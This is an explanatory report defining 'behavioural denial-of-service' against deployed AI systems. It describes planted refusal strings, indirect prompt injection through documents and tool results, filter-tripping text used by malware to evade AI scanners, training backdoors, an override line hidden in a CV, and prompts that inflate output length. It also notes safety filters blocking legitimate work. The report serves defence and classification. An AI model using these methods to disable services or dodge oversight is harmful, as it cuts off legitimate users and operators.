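# Behavioural Denial-of-Service Attacks on Deployed AI Systems

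## How a running AI system can fail to serve its users

A behavioural denial-of-service attack makes a running AI system useless to its users by changing how it responds, while the underlying computers keep working. For example, an attacker might plant a short passage in one of the documents that a company's assistant searches to answer staff questions. When the assistant reads the passage, it refuses the current question and every ordinary question that follows, while the server monitors show normal operation.

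That case is a composite of real parts. Nick Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, described how it could happen to software built on Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. Anthropic had published a refusal test string, a fixed run of characters that made Claude refuse, so that developers could test how their programs handled refusals. Anyone who could slip the string into a document, a support ticket or a shared chat could trigger the same refusal. According to Frichette, Anthropic had patched this by May 2026, but by then someone had already tried it. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026) is a post published in the name of "tom", an AI agent built on Claude (an agent is software that calls a model repeatedly and acts on its output). Tom's sessions failed each time its scheduled program fetched a Wikipedia talk page where someone had left the string, and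 finding the cause took twelve hours. This is a single self-reported incident, but the mechanism is consistent with Anthropic's documentation.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security sorts harm by whether an attacker damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. The US federal standard FIPS 199, as reproduced by InterPARES Trust, defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on who may see and disclose information, and integrity as guarding against its improper modification or destruction. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines availability as "timely and reliable access to and use of information". A leaked customer list is a loss of confidentiality, an altered bank balance is a loss of integrity, and a website that will not load is a loss of availability.

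The scheme applies to AI with small changes. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) replaces "confidentiality" with "privacy" and, for generative systems, adds a fourth aim, misuse enablement, which means getting around the restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's refusals, serves that fourth aim. An attacker who wants the system to refuse has the opposite goal and harms its availability. NIST's definition of an availability attack on a generative system covers interference with other people's timely and consistent access to its "outputs or functionality". A server that answers every request within a second but never returns anything usable would count as unavailable under that definition.

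A denial-of-service attack is a deliberate attack on availability. *Understanding Denial-of-Service Attacks*, a public guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes the familiar form, in which an attacker floods a machine or network with traffic until it cannot respond or crashes, and legitimate users lose access to their email, websites or bank accounts. Attackers often send the traffic from many machines at once, which makes the attack "distributed". In guidance issued with the FBI and a body that shares threat information among US states, CISA (2024) divided distributed attacks into those that use up bandwidth, those that exploit weaknesses in network protocols, and those that exploit a flaw in a particular application or service.

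Flooding is the usual method, but not every definition requires it. NIST's glossary entry *denial of service (DoS)* defines the term by its result alone: the prevention of authorised access to resources, or the delaying of time-critical operations, where "time-critical" may mean milliseconds or hours. Engineers who run factories and drilling rigs use the term more broadly. IADC Lexicon's *Denial of Service* includes a note from a 2007 industrial-control standard that the term can cover loss of process function as well as loss of data communications, so a pump that stops working counts even if the network around it is healthy. France's definition of availability, in a collection of national definitions by the research organisation Fraunhofer, also depends on whether the "expected service" happens in the desired time. These definitions were written for ordinary computers and machinery, not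 chatbots, but they show that security people were judging availability by the service delivered well before language models arrived.

### The path of a request

NIST uses a financial assistant as an example of a deployed system. A user asks for ACME's net income in the first quarter of 2020 and gets a figure. The user then asks, "What was their operating cash flow?" Several components handle this second question before the user gets an answer, and the request can fail at each one.

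The operator, the business that runs the assistant, gives the model standing instructions in a system prompt. For example, the prompt might tell the model to be a helpful financial assistant and to be concise. Users normally cannot change this text, although Frichette points out that some applications insert fields filled in by users directly into it. Operators can also stop their own system by accident. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns developers that a system prompt or tool description asking Claude to write out its internal reasoning can cause the whole request to be declined.

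The user's message comes next, together with the conversation so far. The model needs the earlier turn about ACME to interpret "their" in the question, but it does not retain the conversation between requests by itself, so the application stores the exchange and resends it every time. In a private chat, only the user and the assistant have written that history, but any participant in a shared chat can add to it.

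ACME's accounts may not have been in the model's training data, so the application looks them up. In this step, called retrieval or retrieval-augmented generation, a search program picks out documents that seem relevant to the question, and the application adds their text to the model's input. Here it finds an announcement of ACME's results and a financial statement. Anyone who can write to the collection can therefore add text to the model's input. Depending on the company, that may include a colleague editing a wiki page or a customer opening a support ticket. PoisonedRAG is an attack that plants false answers in such a collection. According to *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025), the search must retrieve the planted text for the targeted question, and the text must produce the intended answer once the model reads it. The same conditions should apply to text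 meant to cause a refusal. One bad document about ACME might stop the model from answering questions about cash flow without affecting questions about holiday allowances.

If the assistant is an agent, it can also use tools to open a web page, run a program or query another company's service. The results become part of the model's input for the next step. They may include log files, error reports or whole web pages, and may be written by people the operator doesn't know. Tom's case is an example, since anyone with a Wikipedia account can edit a talk page. A single unusable result can stop an agent halfway through a long task.

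The instructions, conversation history, documents and tool results together make up the context. The model reads it and either writes an answer or declines to. A safety filter, which many vendors call a guardrail, is a separate classifier that checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks what it classifies as dangerous. Finally, the application controls what the user sees. It might show the answer, an apology or an empty box, or it might try again with a different model. Anthropic sells this last option as a service for most of its recent models, but if the second model is overloaded or has reached its usage limit, the service returns the original refusal.

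The server monitors in the opening case raise no alarm because refusals are reported as successes. When Claude's filter blocks a request, the application receives HTTP status 200, the standard code for success, with a field that gives refusal as the reason for stopping. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* states that monitoring based only on error rates will miss refusals. Refused requests submitted in bulk are also marked "succeeded". A team that counts refusals separately would notice a jump at once.

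### Why planted text can change what a model does

An AI model receives the operator's system prompt and a stranger's text from a web page in the same stream. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes an example in a tool that checks software for malicious code. The operator tells the model that it is a malware analyst, and the suspect file follows directly after this instruction. The model reads the two as one run of text and has no dependable way to tell where the instruction ends.

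A language model predicts the most likely next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that inside the model there is no "data" and there are no "instructions", only the next token. Developers can label outside material as data and train a model to give priority to its operator. In his view, both methods impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not contain. They make attacks less likely to work but cannot rule them out.

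Older systems had the same fault of mixing commands with data, and engineers fixed it by separating the two. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how a redesign that became standard in the 1980s moved the control signals to a separate channel, where whistling could not reach them. Databases had SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so that the entry can never run as a command.

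Cohen and David C agree about the cause of prompt injection but disagree about whether comparing it to SQL injection helps. Cohen calls them the same old mistake. David C calls the comparison dangerous because he worries that engineers who hear "SQL injection" will expect an equivalent fix, and he thinks there is a good chance that none will ever arrive. He seems to be right on the technical point, because the telephone and database repairs both depended on a second channel, and NIST also describes generative models as combining the data and instruction channels.

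Exploiting this is called prompt injection. It is direct when the attacker is the system's own user and types the text in. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in material that a model will read, in order to change what the model does, and may never access the system. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

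Indirect prompt injection matters far more for availability than direct prompting does. A third party who plants text in a shared source can stop the work of everyone whose queries retrieve it, whereas a user who disrupts a private session mostly inconveniences one person. NIST lists misuse, privacy and integrity as attackers' goals in direct prompting, but puts availability first in its list for indirect injection. According to NIST, planted text can make the model useless for every task or disable one capability, for instance by telling a chatbot that it is not allowed to use its search tool.

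### A refusal by the model and a block by the filter

A user who sees "I can't help with that" can't tell which of two mechanisms produced it. The model may have learned in training to refuse certain requests, and write a refusal as it would any other answer. Or a safety filter may have classified the input or the partial output as dangerous and cut the response off, whatever the model would have written next.

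Cohen saw the second mechanism when he gave several models a malicious file that opened with text designed to trigger a filter. In the blocked cases, the model was able to do the job and had already begun to point out the suspicious code when the filter replaced its unfinished analysis with a flat refusal. Cohen also notes that the filter evaluates the entire input at once, so the same text at the bottom of the file would still have blocked a scanner that reads whole files.

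Text can trip a filter just by resembling something forbidden. It does not have to be an instruction, and the model does not have to obey it. Even if researchers built a model that separated instructions from data perfectly, an application whose filter scans all incoming text would still stop when it reached such text planted by an attacker.

Filters also block harmless material when there is no attack. Anthropic sorts its blocks into named categories, including cyber harm, biological harm and help with building competing AI models, and acknowledges that legitimate work can trigger all three. The company does not charge for a cyber block that comes before any output. It does charge for blocks in the other two categories, where it says it measures few false alarms. This pricing suggests that the cyber filter blocks legitimate work more often than the other two.

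It can be hard to tell from outside whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it. According to Anthropic, Claude's own refusals arrive as ordinary text, filter blocks carry the refusal marker, and input that fails basic validation returns a conventional error code. But Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, written for one of its models, describes both kinds of refusal as arriving with the same marker. It directs developers to a category field that names the responsible filter, though that field can be empty. The distinction matters in practice because Anthropic sets filters separately for each model, so a blocked request will usually fail again on the same model but get an answer from another Claude model.

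### Causes that stay in the system

A single refusal can turn into an outage when an application stores conversation history, because it resends the earlier turns, including the offending passage, with each new question. The filter may then block a question about cash flow, for example, because of something that entered the conversation an hour earlier. Anthropic instructs developers to remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or to clear the conversation, and warns that continuing without doing so will bring more refusals. Once its retry service has moved a conversation to a second model, later turns go straight to that model for about an hour, to avoid an attempt that the filter would predictably decline. The patch of May 2026 removed one string that could start this, but any other text that a filter blocks can still cause repeated refusals if the application keeps resending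 it.

Tom's operators first removed the agent's Wikipedia task, but its sessions kept failing. *The Refusal String Attack* describes the eventual fix, which was to add code that replaces the string before it reaches the model and to clear the context left over from earlier runs. The leftover context would explain why removing the task did not work, although the post does not state this explicitly.

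Clearing the history does not remove a backdoor, a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An attacker can plant one by slipping doctored examples into the training data, or by publishing a finished model that already contains it for others to build on. According to Xu and Parhi, a backdoor that suits an attacker fires reliably when the trigger appears, leaves performance on clean input unharmed, blends in with normal data, and works across different datasets and models. A backdoor that leaves clean performance unharmed is hard to detect, since the tests may not have included the trigger. The usual published examples make a model give a wrong answer or drop its safeguards, but NIST also mentions training-data attacks that produce degenerate output whenever a query contains a certain word. It cites research in which backdoors survived both additional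 safety training and fine-tuning, the extra training a customer gives a model for a particular job. An operator who builds on somebody else's model may therefore inherit a backdoor that lets an attacker disable it, and inspecting the documents or the conversation would not reveal it.

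## What counts as a behavioural denial-of-service

"Behavioural denial-of-service" is not a standard term. Researchers have described attacks of this kind since at least 2023, but mostly as one entry in a longer list of what planted text can do to a language model. The catalogues that security teams use have no category that clearly fits them.

### Where the idea comes from

Shortly after Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where a chatbot will read it. The paper sorted the familiar computer security threats that an attacker could carry out this way into six groups. One was availability, which included making the model useless to its user, blocking a single capability, corrupting what the model sends to a search engine or gets back from it, and slowing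 the model down with a long background task.

Of these, only the background task works by using up computing time. The group is mixed because Greshake and colleagues sorted attacks by threat rather than technique, and for users a very slow chatbot is little better than one that doesn't answer. They noted that an attack that adds computation may hurt the company running the service more than the user. They also expected availability attacks to do more harm if the planted text reached a system's long-term memory. In a test application built on GPT-4, they showed that planted text could survive a reset. The model saved part of the text as a note and was influenced by it again when the user later asked it to read the last conversation from memory.

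NIST kept the same grouping in 2025. Its entry on availability attacks through indirect injection lists three techniques: forbidding the model to use a tool, setting it a time-consuming task before it answers, and making it format its output in a way that disrupts the service. In one example of the formatting technique, the model replaces letters with look-alike characters, which breaks the next program that uses the text. In the other, the model produces an end-of-text marker, and the user receives an empty reply. Muting a model therefore has no entry of its own in this edition. NIST describes these methods as proofs of concept and credits each of them to Greshake and colleagues, so the entry gives the 2023 paper official standing but adds no new evidence.

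The closest published term to "behavioural denial-of-service" is "semantic denial of service". Steinberg and Gal (2026) use it in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* for an attack in which someone plays a short safety warning near a simulated robot and the language model controlling the robot halts it. They write that a classical attack exhausts computing power or bandwidth, while theirs "targets behavior rather than infrastructure". They class it as an attack on availability because the attacker isn't trying to make the robot act harmfully or to obtain its data.

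"Semantic" is too narrow for the whole category. The warnings work through their meaning, but Anthropic's refusal test string had no meaning and still made Claude refuse. Steinberg and Gal distinguish their attack from FreezeVLA, which paralyses robots with specially altered images, because the two reach the same outcome by different mechanisms. "Behavioural" covers all three, because in each case the model or its filter takes in some content and the system stops doing its job.

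### How OWASP and MITRE classify such attacks

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released a new top ten for applications built on language models in August 2026. None of the headings, as given in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, specifically covers a loss of service through refusal or useless output. "Prompt injection", in first place, covers the usual method of attack, whatever the result. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) connects "unbounded consumption", which sounds closer, with the exhaustion of resources and money. The project's leaders say "misinformation" can lead to "operational disruption", but they are describing wrong, incomplete or misleading output that people or other programs believe. A flat refusal doesn't fit that description because it doesn't mislead anyone.

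OWASP's picture of an attack has the same gap. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes a target with three rings. Attacks enter at the outer ring, for example through prompt injection, and weaknesses such as excessive autonomy amplify them in the middle. The centre holds three final impacts: stolen data, overconsumed resources and operational misinformation. Text that makes an assistant refuse every question would enter at the outer ring but fit none of these impacts. OWASP's leaders assign risks to a separate list for agents once a model has tools to call and memory that lasts between sessions. A case like Tom's, where an agent failed each time it fetched a Wikipedia page, would probably belong on that list.

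MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, catalogues the techniques attackers use against AI in *ATLAS* (2026). Its entry "Denial of AI Service" covers only floods of requests and inputs that demand large amounts of useless computation. Neither would explain an assistant that refuses promptly on an idle server. The entry "Erode AI Model Integrity" is closer in its effects, because the attacker degrades a model's performance until people lose confidence in it and the victim goes back to doing automated tasks by hand. Another entry covers attackers who bury a system in junk so that human analysts waste their time on false detections. A forced refusal fits none of these entries without stretching the wording. It does fit MITRE's general description of "Impact", the stage of an attack at which the damage happens, which includes disrupting availability by manipulating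 business processes.

Such attacks are harder to count without a heading of their own. Help Net Security reports that OWASP's 2026 ranking gave a quarter of its weight to 6,639 recorded incidents, in which even prompt injection hardly appeared. OWASP says this is because companies block most attempts before they become incidents. Forced refusals could be rare in the records for the same reason, or because people record them as ordinary outages.

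### The definition

A behavioural denial-of-service is a deliberate act that stops a running AI system from doing its legitimate users' work through the way the model or its safety filter responds to content. That gives four conditions:

1. Someone acts deliberately.
2. The system is running and has resources to spare.
3. People entitled to the service lose it.
4. They lose it because of how the system responds to content.

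Intent is the condition most open to doubt. A customer who can't get an answer about a refund is no better off if nobody intended the failure, and the NIST glossary defines denial of service by its result, without reference to motive. If a security officer copies a text that trips the filter into the company wiki to warn colleagues, and the staff assistant stops working, the damage and the repair are the same as if a saboteur had put it there.

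Intent has little bearing on the damage already done, but it matters a good deal for what the victim can expect after the repair. The officer will apologise and leave the page alone, while a saboteur may put the text back in another document, reword it to get past the patch, or wait for the day of a product launch. An operator can clean up after each accident, but defending against an adversary requires controlling who can write to the assistant's sources. In the first hours of an outage, nobody may know whether it was deliberate, so "suspected attack" is the accurate label at that stage.

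An act counts as a behavioural denial-of-service only if the person responsible intends to stop the system from doing its job, either as the goal or as a means to something else. A malware author's act qualifies if he plants text to make an AI scanner refuse, because he intends to stop the scanner so that the malware gets through. If a thief plants text to extract customer records and breaks the assistant by mistake, his act is an attempted theft and doesn't qualify, because he didn't intend to stop the assistant from working. A prankster's act qualifies if he means to replace the answers that customers came for, even if he only wants to amuse them.

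The condition about spare resources excludes some attacks that most people would call behavioural. In one MITRE entry, planted instructions change an agent's behaviour so that it repeatedly delegates tasks to itself, using up resources until the system stalls. The condition excludes such cases because they need a different remedy. If ten times the computing power and budget would let users get answers again, the attack is one of resource exhaustion. Those extra resources would not help if the assistant were refusing every question. An agent in an endless loop is harder to classify, because no budget is large enough to finish the loop. It counts as a behavioural attack while there is spare capacity and the agent never returns to the user's task, and as resource exhaustion once the loop has spent the budget or crowded out other users.

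The operator of a system decides who is entitled to use it. A shop may open its assistant to anyone with a question about its goods, while a bank admits only customers who have logged in. The user can also be another program, since NIST's definition of an availability attack includes "other users or processes" among the possible victims. An operator could abuse this power by declaring any use it dislikes to be outside the service and then claiming that nobody lost anything. The definition therefore relies on what the operator offered before the incident, so a shop can't decide after an outage that refund questions were never part of the service.

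A harder case is a criminal who pays for an AI agent and sends it into a company's network, where the company has left a context bomb (text in a decoy file that makes the agent refuse to continue). The criminal is the agent's user and has lost its help, but his right to use the agent does not include breaking into a network with it. The decoy uses the same mechanism as a behavioural denial-of-service but fails the third condition, because the use it stopped was not legitimate. If the same file also stopped an assistant that employees use to search the network, they would lose a service they are entitled to, although the company would have caused that by accident.

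Another question is whether a programmed rule counts as behaviour. An operator might write a rule, with no machine learning, that ends a conversation when a certain word appears, and an attacker might post that word in a shared chat. If this counts, the category seems to include much older attacks, such as locking someone out of an account by repeatedly entering the wrong password. If it doesn't, the category may lose one of its clearest examples, a fixed string that makes a model refuse, because that looks more like a programmed rule than a learned judgement.

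It makes more sense to classify a component by what it does than by how it was built. A rule that reads a conversation and decides whether the assistant may answer acts as a safety filter, so it counts whether it is a word list or a neural network. A password lockout falls outside the definition because it is triggered by the number of failed attempts, not by the content of what anybody has written. A damaged file that crashes the program opening it is also excluded, because the program fails to process the content rather than responding to it. Oddly, the same word list would count in a shared chat with an assistant but not in a chat room for people only, where there is no AI system to stop.

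A behavioural denial-of-service attack can trigger a response that the model was trained to give. Steinberg and Gal give the example of a warehouse robot that halts when a hidden loudspeaker announces a fault in its motor. The developers trained the model to halt when it hears such a warning, so the attacker doesn't need to exploit a bug or bypass a safety mechanism. The attack is hard to fix because a real warning about the motor would be worded the same way.

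### No answer and a wrong answer

A denial leaves the user without a usable answer, whereas an integrity attack gives the user a wrong answer that they believe. If a planted text makes a shop's assistant reply that it can't discuss delivery, the customer knows the question is unanswered and can phone the shop. If the text makes the assistant falsely say that the shop doesn't deliver to Scotland, a customer in Glasgow may believe it, see no reason to check, and buy elsewhere.

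The literature does not draw the line so firmly. Greshake and colleagues class arbitrarily wrong summaries as an integrity attack. Yet they class corrupted search results as an availability attack, even when the corruption forces the model to make things up, and they call this corruption more dangerous because it is harder to notice. The two cases look the same to a user who believes the made-up output. It would be more consistent to call both integrity attacks and to keep "denial" for output that the user or the next program cannot use.

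NIST's definitions overlap in a different way. It defines an integrity attack as one that forces a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that suits the attacker. An attacker who wants refusals and gets them has arguably done this too. NIST also counts agent hijacking as an integrity attack. A hijacked agent carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's or in addition to it, and if it drops the user's task altogether, the user also loses the service. Such a case can be labelled both an integrity attack and a denial of service, provided the attacker intended the loss of service.

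Whether an attack that produces wrong output counts as a denial of service or an integrity attack depends on whether the output is believed. Gibberish counts as denial because hardly anyone would act on it. A plausible false figure begins as an integrity attack, but once staff have caught several of them, they may sensibly stop using the assistant and return to doing the work by hand, which is the outcome MITRE describes under eroded integrity. The attacker has then caused a loss of availability. This is a real harm of integrity attacks, but calling every one of them a denial of service because users might eventually lose trust would be confusing. When a program reads the output, the test is whether it accepts the answer and goes on to the next step. Text full of look-alike characters that makes the next step fail is therefore a denial, while a well-formed false number that passes through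 is an integrity attack.

### The shop assistant that writes poems

Suppose a visitor persuades a shop's assistant to write poems, although it is supposed to answer questions about kettles, deliveries and returns. He acts deliberately, the servers have capacity to spare, and the assistant changes its behaviour because of what he typed. But the third condition fails because nobody has lost the service: he gets what he asked for, and the next customer who asks about a kettle still gets an answer about it. In NIST's terms, this is closer to misuse enablement, since he has got around the shop's restrictions on what its assistant is for. The shop pays for a few poems. If he requested enough of them to slow the service for everyone else, that would be resource exhaustion.

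Now suppose that he writes a product review containing text that makes the assistant reply to every customer with a poem, and that the assistant reads the shop's reviews before it answers. Someone who asks when a parcel will arrive gets a poem. The output is of the same kind as before, but now all four conditions hold. The customers are entitled to answers about their parcels and don't get them, even though the assistant has refused nothing and every sentence it produces is harmless. The poem doesn't give them a false belief about delivery, so there is no need to call this an integrity attack.

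Small changes to this example would affect whether it counts as a denial-of-service, or how serious it is. If the assistant gave the correct delivery date and then added a poem, customers would be annoyed but would still get their answer. Greshake and colleagues used a similarly mild effect in some of their demonstrations, where the planted text made the model talk like a pirate, which doesn't deny service if the answers are still correct. If the assistant read the review only when someone asked about one particular kettle, the attack would still deny service, but on a small scale, and the shop might not notice for weeks.

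### How much service has to be lost

No published definition gives a percentage at which poor service becomes denial. NIST counts the blocking of a single capability as an availability attack, which is a low bar. A low bar can be criticised for treating one unhelpful reply among thousands as an attack, but a high one would miss cases that matter a great deal to a few people. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 questions a day, 20 of them about refunds, and planted text stops it from answering any of those 20. It fails on 2% of all questions but on every question about refunds. It is better to measure the loss separately for each kind of task and report its size than to argue over whether it passes a threshold.

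Any such measurement has to exclude failures that would have happened without the attack. Net disruption is the share of tasks disrupted under attack minus the share disrupted without one. Suppose an assistant normally fails 10 of 100 test tasks, but fails 70 after someone plants text in its documents. The net disruption is 70% minus 10%, or 60 percentage points.

With only 100 tasks in each condition, chance could also affect the size of the difference. If the two sets are separate random samples, the usual 95% margin of error on that difference is about 11 points either way, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 71 points. Giving the system the same tasks with and without the attack rules out the possibility that one set was harder.

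Steinberg and Gal report both halves of this subtraction for their simulated robots: the disruption rate under attack and the baseline rate without one. They count a decision as disrupted if the model stops, raises a false alarm or merely acknowledges the warning and stalls, because counting only full stops would miss the other two failures. Without an attack, InternVL showed disruption in less than 4% of decisions, while Qwen's rate ranged from 9.8% to 59.8%, depending on the defensive instructions in its prompt. With one of those defences in place, an attack disrupted 98% of Qwen's decisions, but the net figure was only 31.5 percentage points. That implies a baseline of 66.5%, which is above the range Steinberg and Gal give elsewhere, so the exact net figure should be treated with some caution. Either way, the defence itself was causing much of the disruption.

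A low net figure can also mislead, because an attack can add few failures to a system that already fails often. If 90 of 100 tasks fail without an attack, an attack can add at most 10 percentage points. Steinberg and Gal encountered this problem with a version of Qwen whose safety training other developers had removed. Its net disruption was low under most defences and minus 33.2 points under one, meaning it was disrupted less often with the attack than without it. They warn against reading this as resistance, since the model disrupted its own work in 65% to 95% of decisions without any attack. Anyone who publishes a net figure should therefore include the baseline. It also helps to state the loss as a share of the tasks that normally succeed. If 90 tasks normally succeed and only 30 do under attack, users have lost two thirds of the service.

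### Sorting cases

The table applies the definition to invented cases, published experiments and reported incidents. It matters who planted the text because people who change their own session usually get what they wanted, while a third party who plants text takes something from somebody else. The output shows whether a case is a denial or a believed falsehood. The size of a denial is the number of users affected, and even one is enough if that person was entitled to the service.

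| Case | Who plants the text | What comes out | Users hit | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shopper talks the assistant into writing poems | The user himself | The poems he wanted | None | Misuse |
| A planted review makes the assistant write poems | One customer | Poems in place of answers | Every customer | Behavioural denial-of-service |
| A refusal test string sits in a shared company document | Anyone who can edit the document | Refusals | Everyone whose question retrieves the document | Behavioural denial-of-service, if deliberate |
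| Tom's agent fetches a Wikipedia talk page containing the string | Someone editing Wikipedia | Failed sessions | The operators of one agent | Behavioural denial-of-service, if deliberate |
| A loudspeaker plays a false warning to a robot, as in Steinberg and Gal | Someone with access to the robot's surroundings | A halt, a false alarm or a stall | Everyone relying on that robot | Behavioural denial-of-service |
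| Malware carries text that trips an AI scanner's filter | The malware's author | A refusal in place of a verdict | The organisation using the scanner | Behavioural denial-of-service, as a means of evasion |
| A web page makes a chatbot summarise it falsely, as in Greshake and colleagues | The page's author | A wrong summary that readers believe | Everyone who asks about the page | Integrity attack |
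| A web page gives a chatbot a long background task | The page's author | A late answer, or none | Those who ask about the page, and others if capacity runs out | Resource exhaustion, if more capacity would restore the answers |
| A decoy file stops an intruder's agent | The owner of the network | A refusal | The intruder only | Same mechanism, but no legitimate user loses anything |
| A filter blocks a biologist's ordinary question | Nobody | A refusal | Anyone with similar questions | A failure without an attacker |

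## How it differs from exhausting computing resources

Most research on denial of service against language models concerns attacks that use up computing time, memory or money. These attacks are not behavioural, because the second condition of the definition requires that the system still has resources to spare. The two kinds are easy to confuse because both can arrive as ordinary text. Xu and Parhi, for example, define denial of service as overwhelming a service's resources, but one of the three attacks they include works through a model's safeguards.

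### Why long answers are expensive

A language model reads its whole input in one pass but writes its answer one token at a time. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that every new token takes another full pass through the model, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the answer. The server also keeps intermediate results for every token so far in the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs), so longer answers take up more memory. The answer stops when the model produces a token marking the end or reaches a limit set by the operator. Most resource-exhaustion attacks on language models try to delay this end marker.

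The idea goes back to sponge examples in 2021. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) describes these as inputs that push a model towards its worst-case time and energy use. A genetic algorithm produced them by changing words over many rounds and keeping the versions that used the most time or energy.

In 2024 it was still hard to get a very long answer from a model just by asking. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models*, gave seven models plain requests for up to 16,000 words, lines or repetitions, and the answers averaged less than 2,000 tokens. They concluded that a model rarely writes more than the longest answer it saw during fine-tuning, so an attacker could raise the limit by supplying one very long training example. For less than a dollar, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten examples, one of them poisoned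 this way. When asked to repeat something, the poisoned model wrote its maximum of 16,384 tokens every time, while a version trained on clean examples averaged 489. The poisoning left ordinary answers as long and as good as before, whereas other kinds make a model write gibberish.

ThinkTrap needs no access to the training data. It searches for 20-token prompts that produce long answers, measuring only the length of each answer. Li and colleagues tried it on eight models and could push them to the test's limit of just over 4,000 tokens. The search cost between about 2 and 44 cents for the three models they priced. They then attacked a small model on their own server with ten prompts a minute, a rate they say commercial services commonly allow. After 80 prompts, the GPUs ran out of memory and many requests failed. Throughput fell to as little as 1% of normal.

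That last figure needs some caution because the paper's introduction describes a server with 16 processors and five prompts a minute, while the evaluation describes four consumer GPUs and ten prompts a minute. Li and colleagues measured only answer length on commercial models, so the paper doesn't show that anyone could slow down a large commercial service this way.

More recent work suggests that an attacker may not need to search. For *BenchOverflow* (2026), Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid of the security company DeepKeep wrote nine kinds of plain request that invite long answers, such as asking for thousands of items or for a story without an end. They ran 100 prompts of each kind four times on nine models, including GPT-5, with a limit of 5,000 tokens. All nine models wrote much more than they did for ordinary questions, and requests that specified an extreme length were among those that hit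 the limit most often. These results are a clear change from the 2,000-token averages of 2024, although the models and prompts were different. Li and colleagues had failed to attack many early models, such as Llama 2, which they thought couldn't write long enough answers.

Refusing such requests doesn't always save computing time. When Feiglin and colleagues asked models to list every item in a vast category, they refused between 45% and 93% of the time, usually briefly. But with other prompts, GPT-5 and several smaller models sometimes declined and then wrote almost 5,000 tokens anyway. Adding a reminder to be concise shortened most answers but could also make them less accurate. On ordinary questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average answer shrank from 647 tokens to 51, and its share of fully correct answers fell from 93.2% to 54.8%. GPT-5's answers also got shorter, but they were no less accurate.

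Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NaturalSloth*, also found that natural-sounding instructions were enough to make a wide range of commercial and open models produce excessive output. They started with human-written requests for impractical and meaningless tasks, and used several AI agents to expand these into a larger set. Combining the requests with jailbreaks increased the output further, and existing defences had significant limitations.

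### A service under each kind of attack

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests a minute and answers each with 500 tokens, and its hardware can produce at most 500,000 tokens a minute. An attacker then sends 25 requests a minute that each produce 16,000 tokens. These use 400,000 tokens, leaving 100,000, which is enough for 200 legitimate requests. The attacker sends less than 3% of all requests, but 800 of the 1,000 legitimate requests each minute go unanswered.

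Now suppose the attacker plants one document that makes the assistant refuse, and the assistant retrieves it in 30% of requests. The 300 affected users each get a 20-token refusal, for a total of 6,000 tokens. The other 700 get their usual answers, which take 350,000 tokens. The load falls from 500,000 tokens to 356,000, even though nearly a third of users have lost the service. If all 300 tried ten more times and were refused each time, the load would still reach only 416,000 tokens.

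The example counts only the tokens that the model writes, and it makes the first attack look easier than it would be. A 16,000-token answer takes about nine minutes at 35 milliseconds a token, the speed that Wang, Fan and colleagues measured for a small model under normal load in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026), so the attacker would have to keep sending requests for that long before the attack took full effect. At $10 per million output tokens, the mid-2025 price that Li and colleagues give for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attack would cost $240 an hour. The invented service is also small. Li and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 88.8 billion tokens in one week of June 2025, or nearly 9 million a minute, so the attack's 400,000 a minute would add less than 5%.

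Modern server software also partly protects other users. Older software processed requests in fixed batches, so a short request had to wait for the longest one in its batch. Modern software uses continuous batching, in which a new request takes the place of each one that finishes. Wang and colleagues tested this on a single GPU and found that other users' requests took only slightly longer even when 50–75% of queries were malicious. They put the increase at 3–5.7% but also describe it as a rise from 7 to 8 seconds, which would be about 14%. ThinkTrap did much more damage, perhaps partly because its most severe results came from a general-purpose software library rather than a dedicated serving system like the one Wang and colleagues used.

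Their later tests are less reassuring. ExtendAttack, an existing method, raised the average wait for the first token from 0.08 seconds to 13.29 seconds on one of three models. On another model, their own attack, which exploits the moments when the server's memory is nearly full, raised the wait from 0.15 seconds to between 11 and 36 seconds. Once the memory is full, the server can't admit new requests even if its processors have spare capacity. Continuous batching therefore helps only until the long answers fill the memory, and the loss of 800 answers in the example is best read as a worst case.

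### Monitoring, duration and rate limits

In the first attack, an operator would see memory fill up, queues grow and bills rise. In the second, the average answer shrinks from 500 tokens to 356, and response times may even improve. An operator who monitored only the hardware could mistake this for light traffic. Low usage is a useful clue but not a reliable test, because the load wouldn't fall if the planted document produced 500-token poems instead of refusals.

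The two kinds of attack also affect different people. When servers run out of capacity, everyone who shares them can lose service, whatever they ask about. When the attack uses up a budget instead, the account holder pays. Security researchers call this "denial of wallet". A behavioural attack that relies on a planted document affects only people whose questions retrieve that document.

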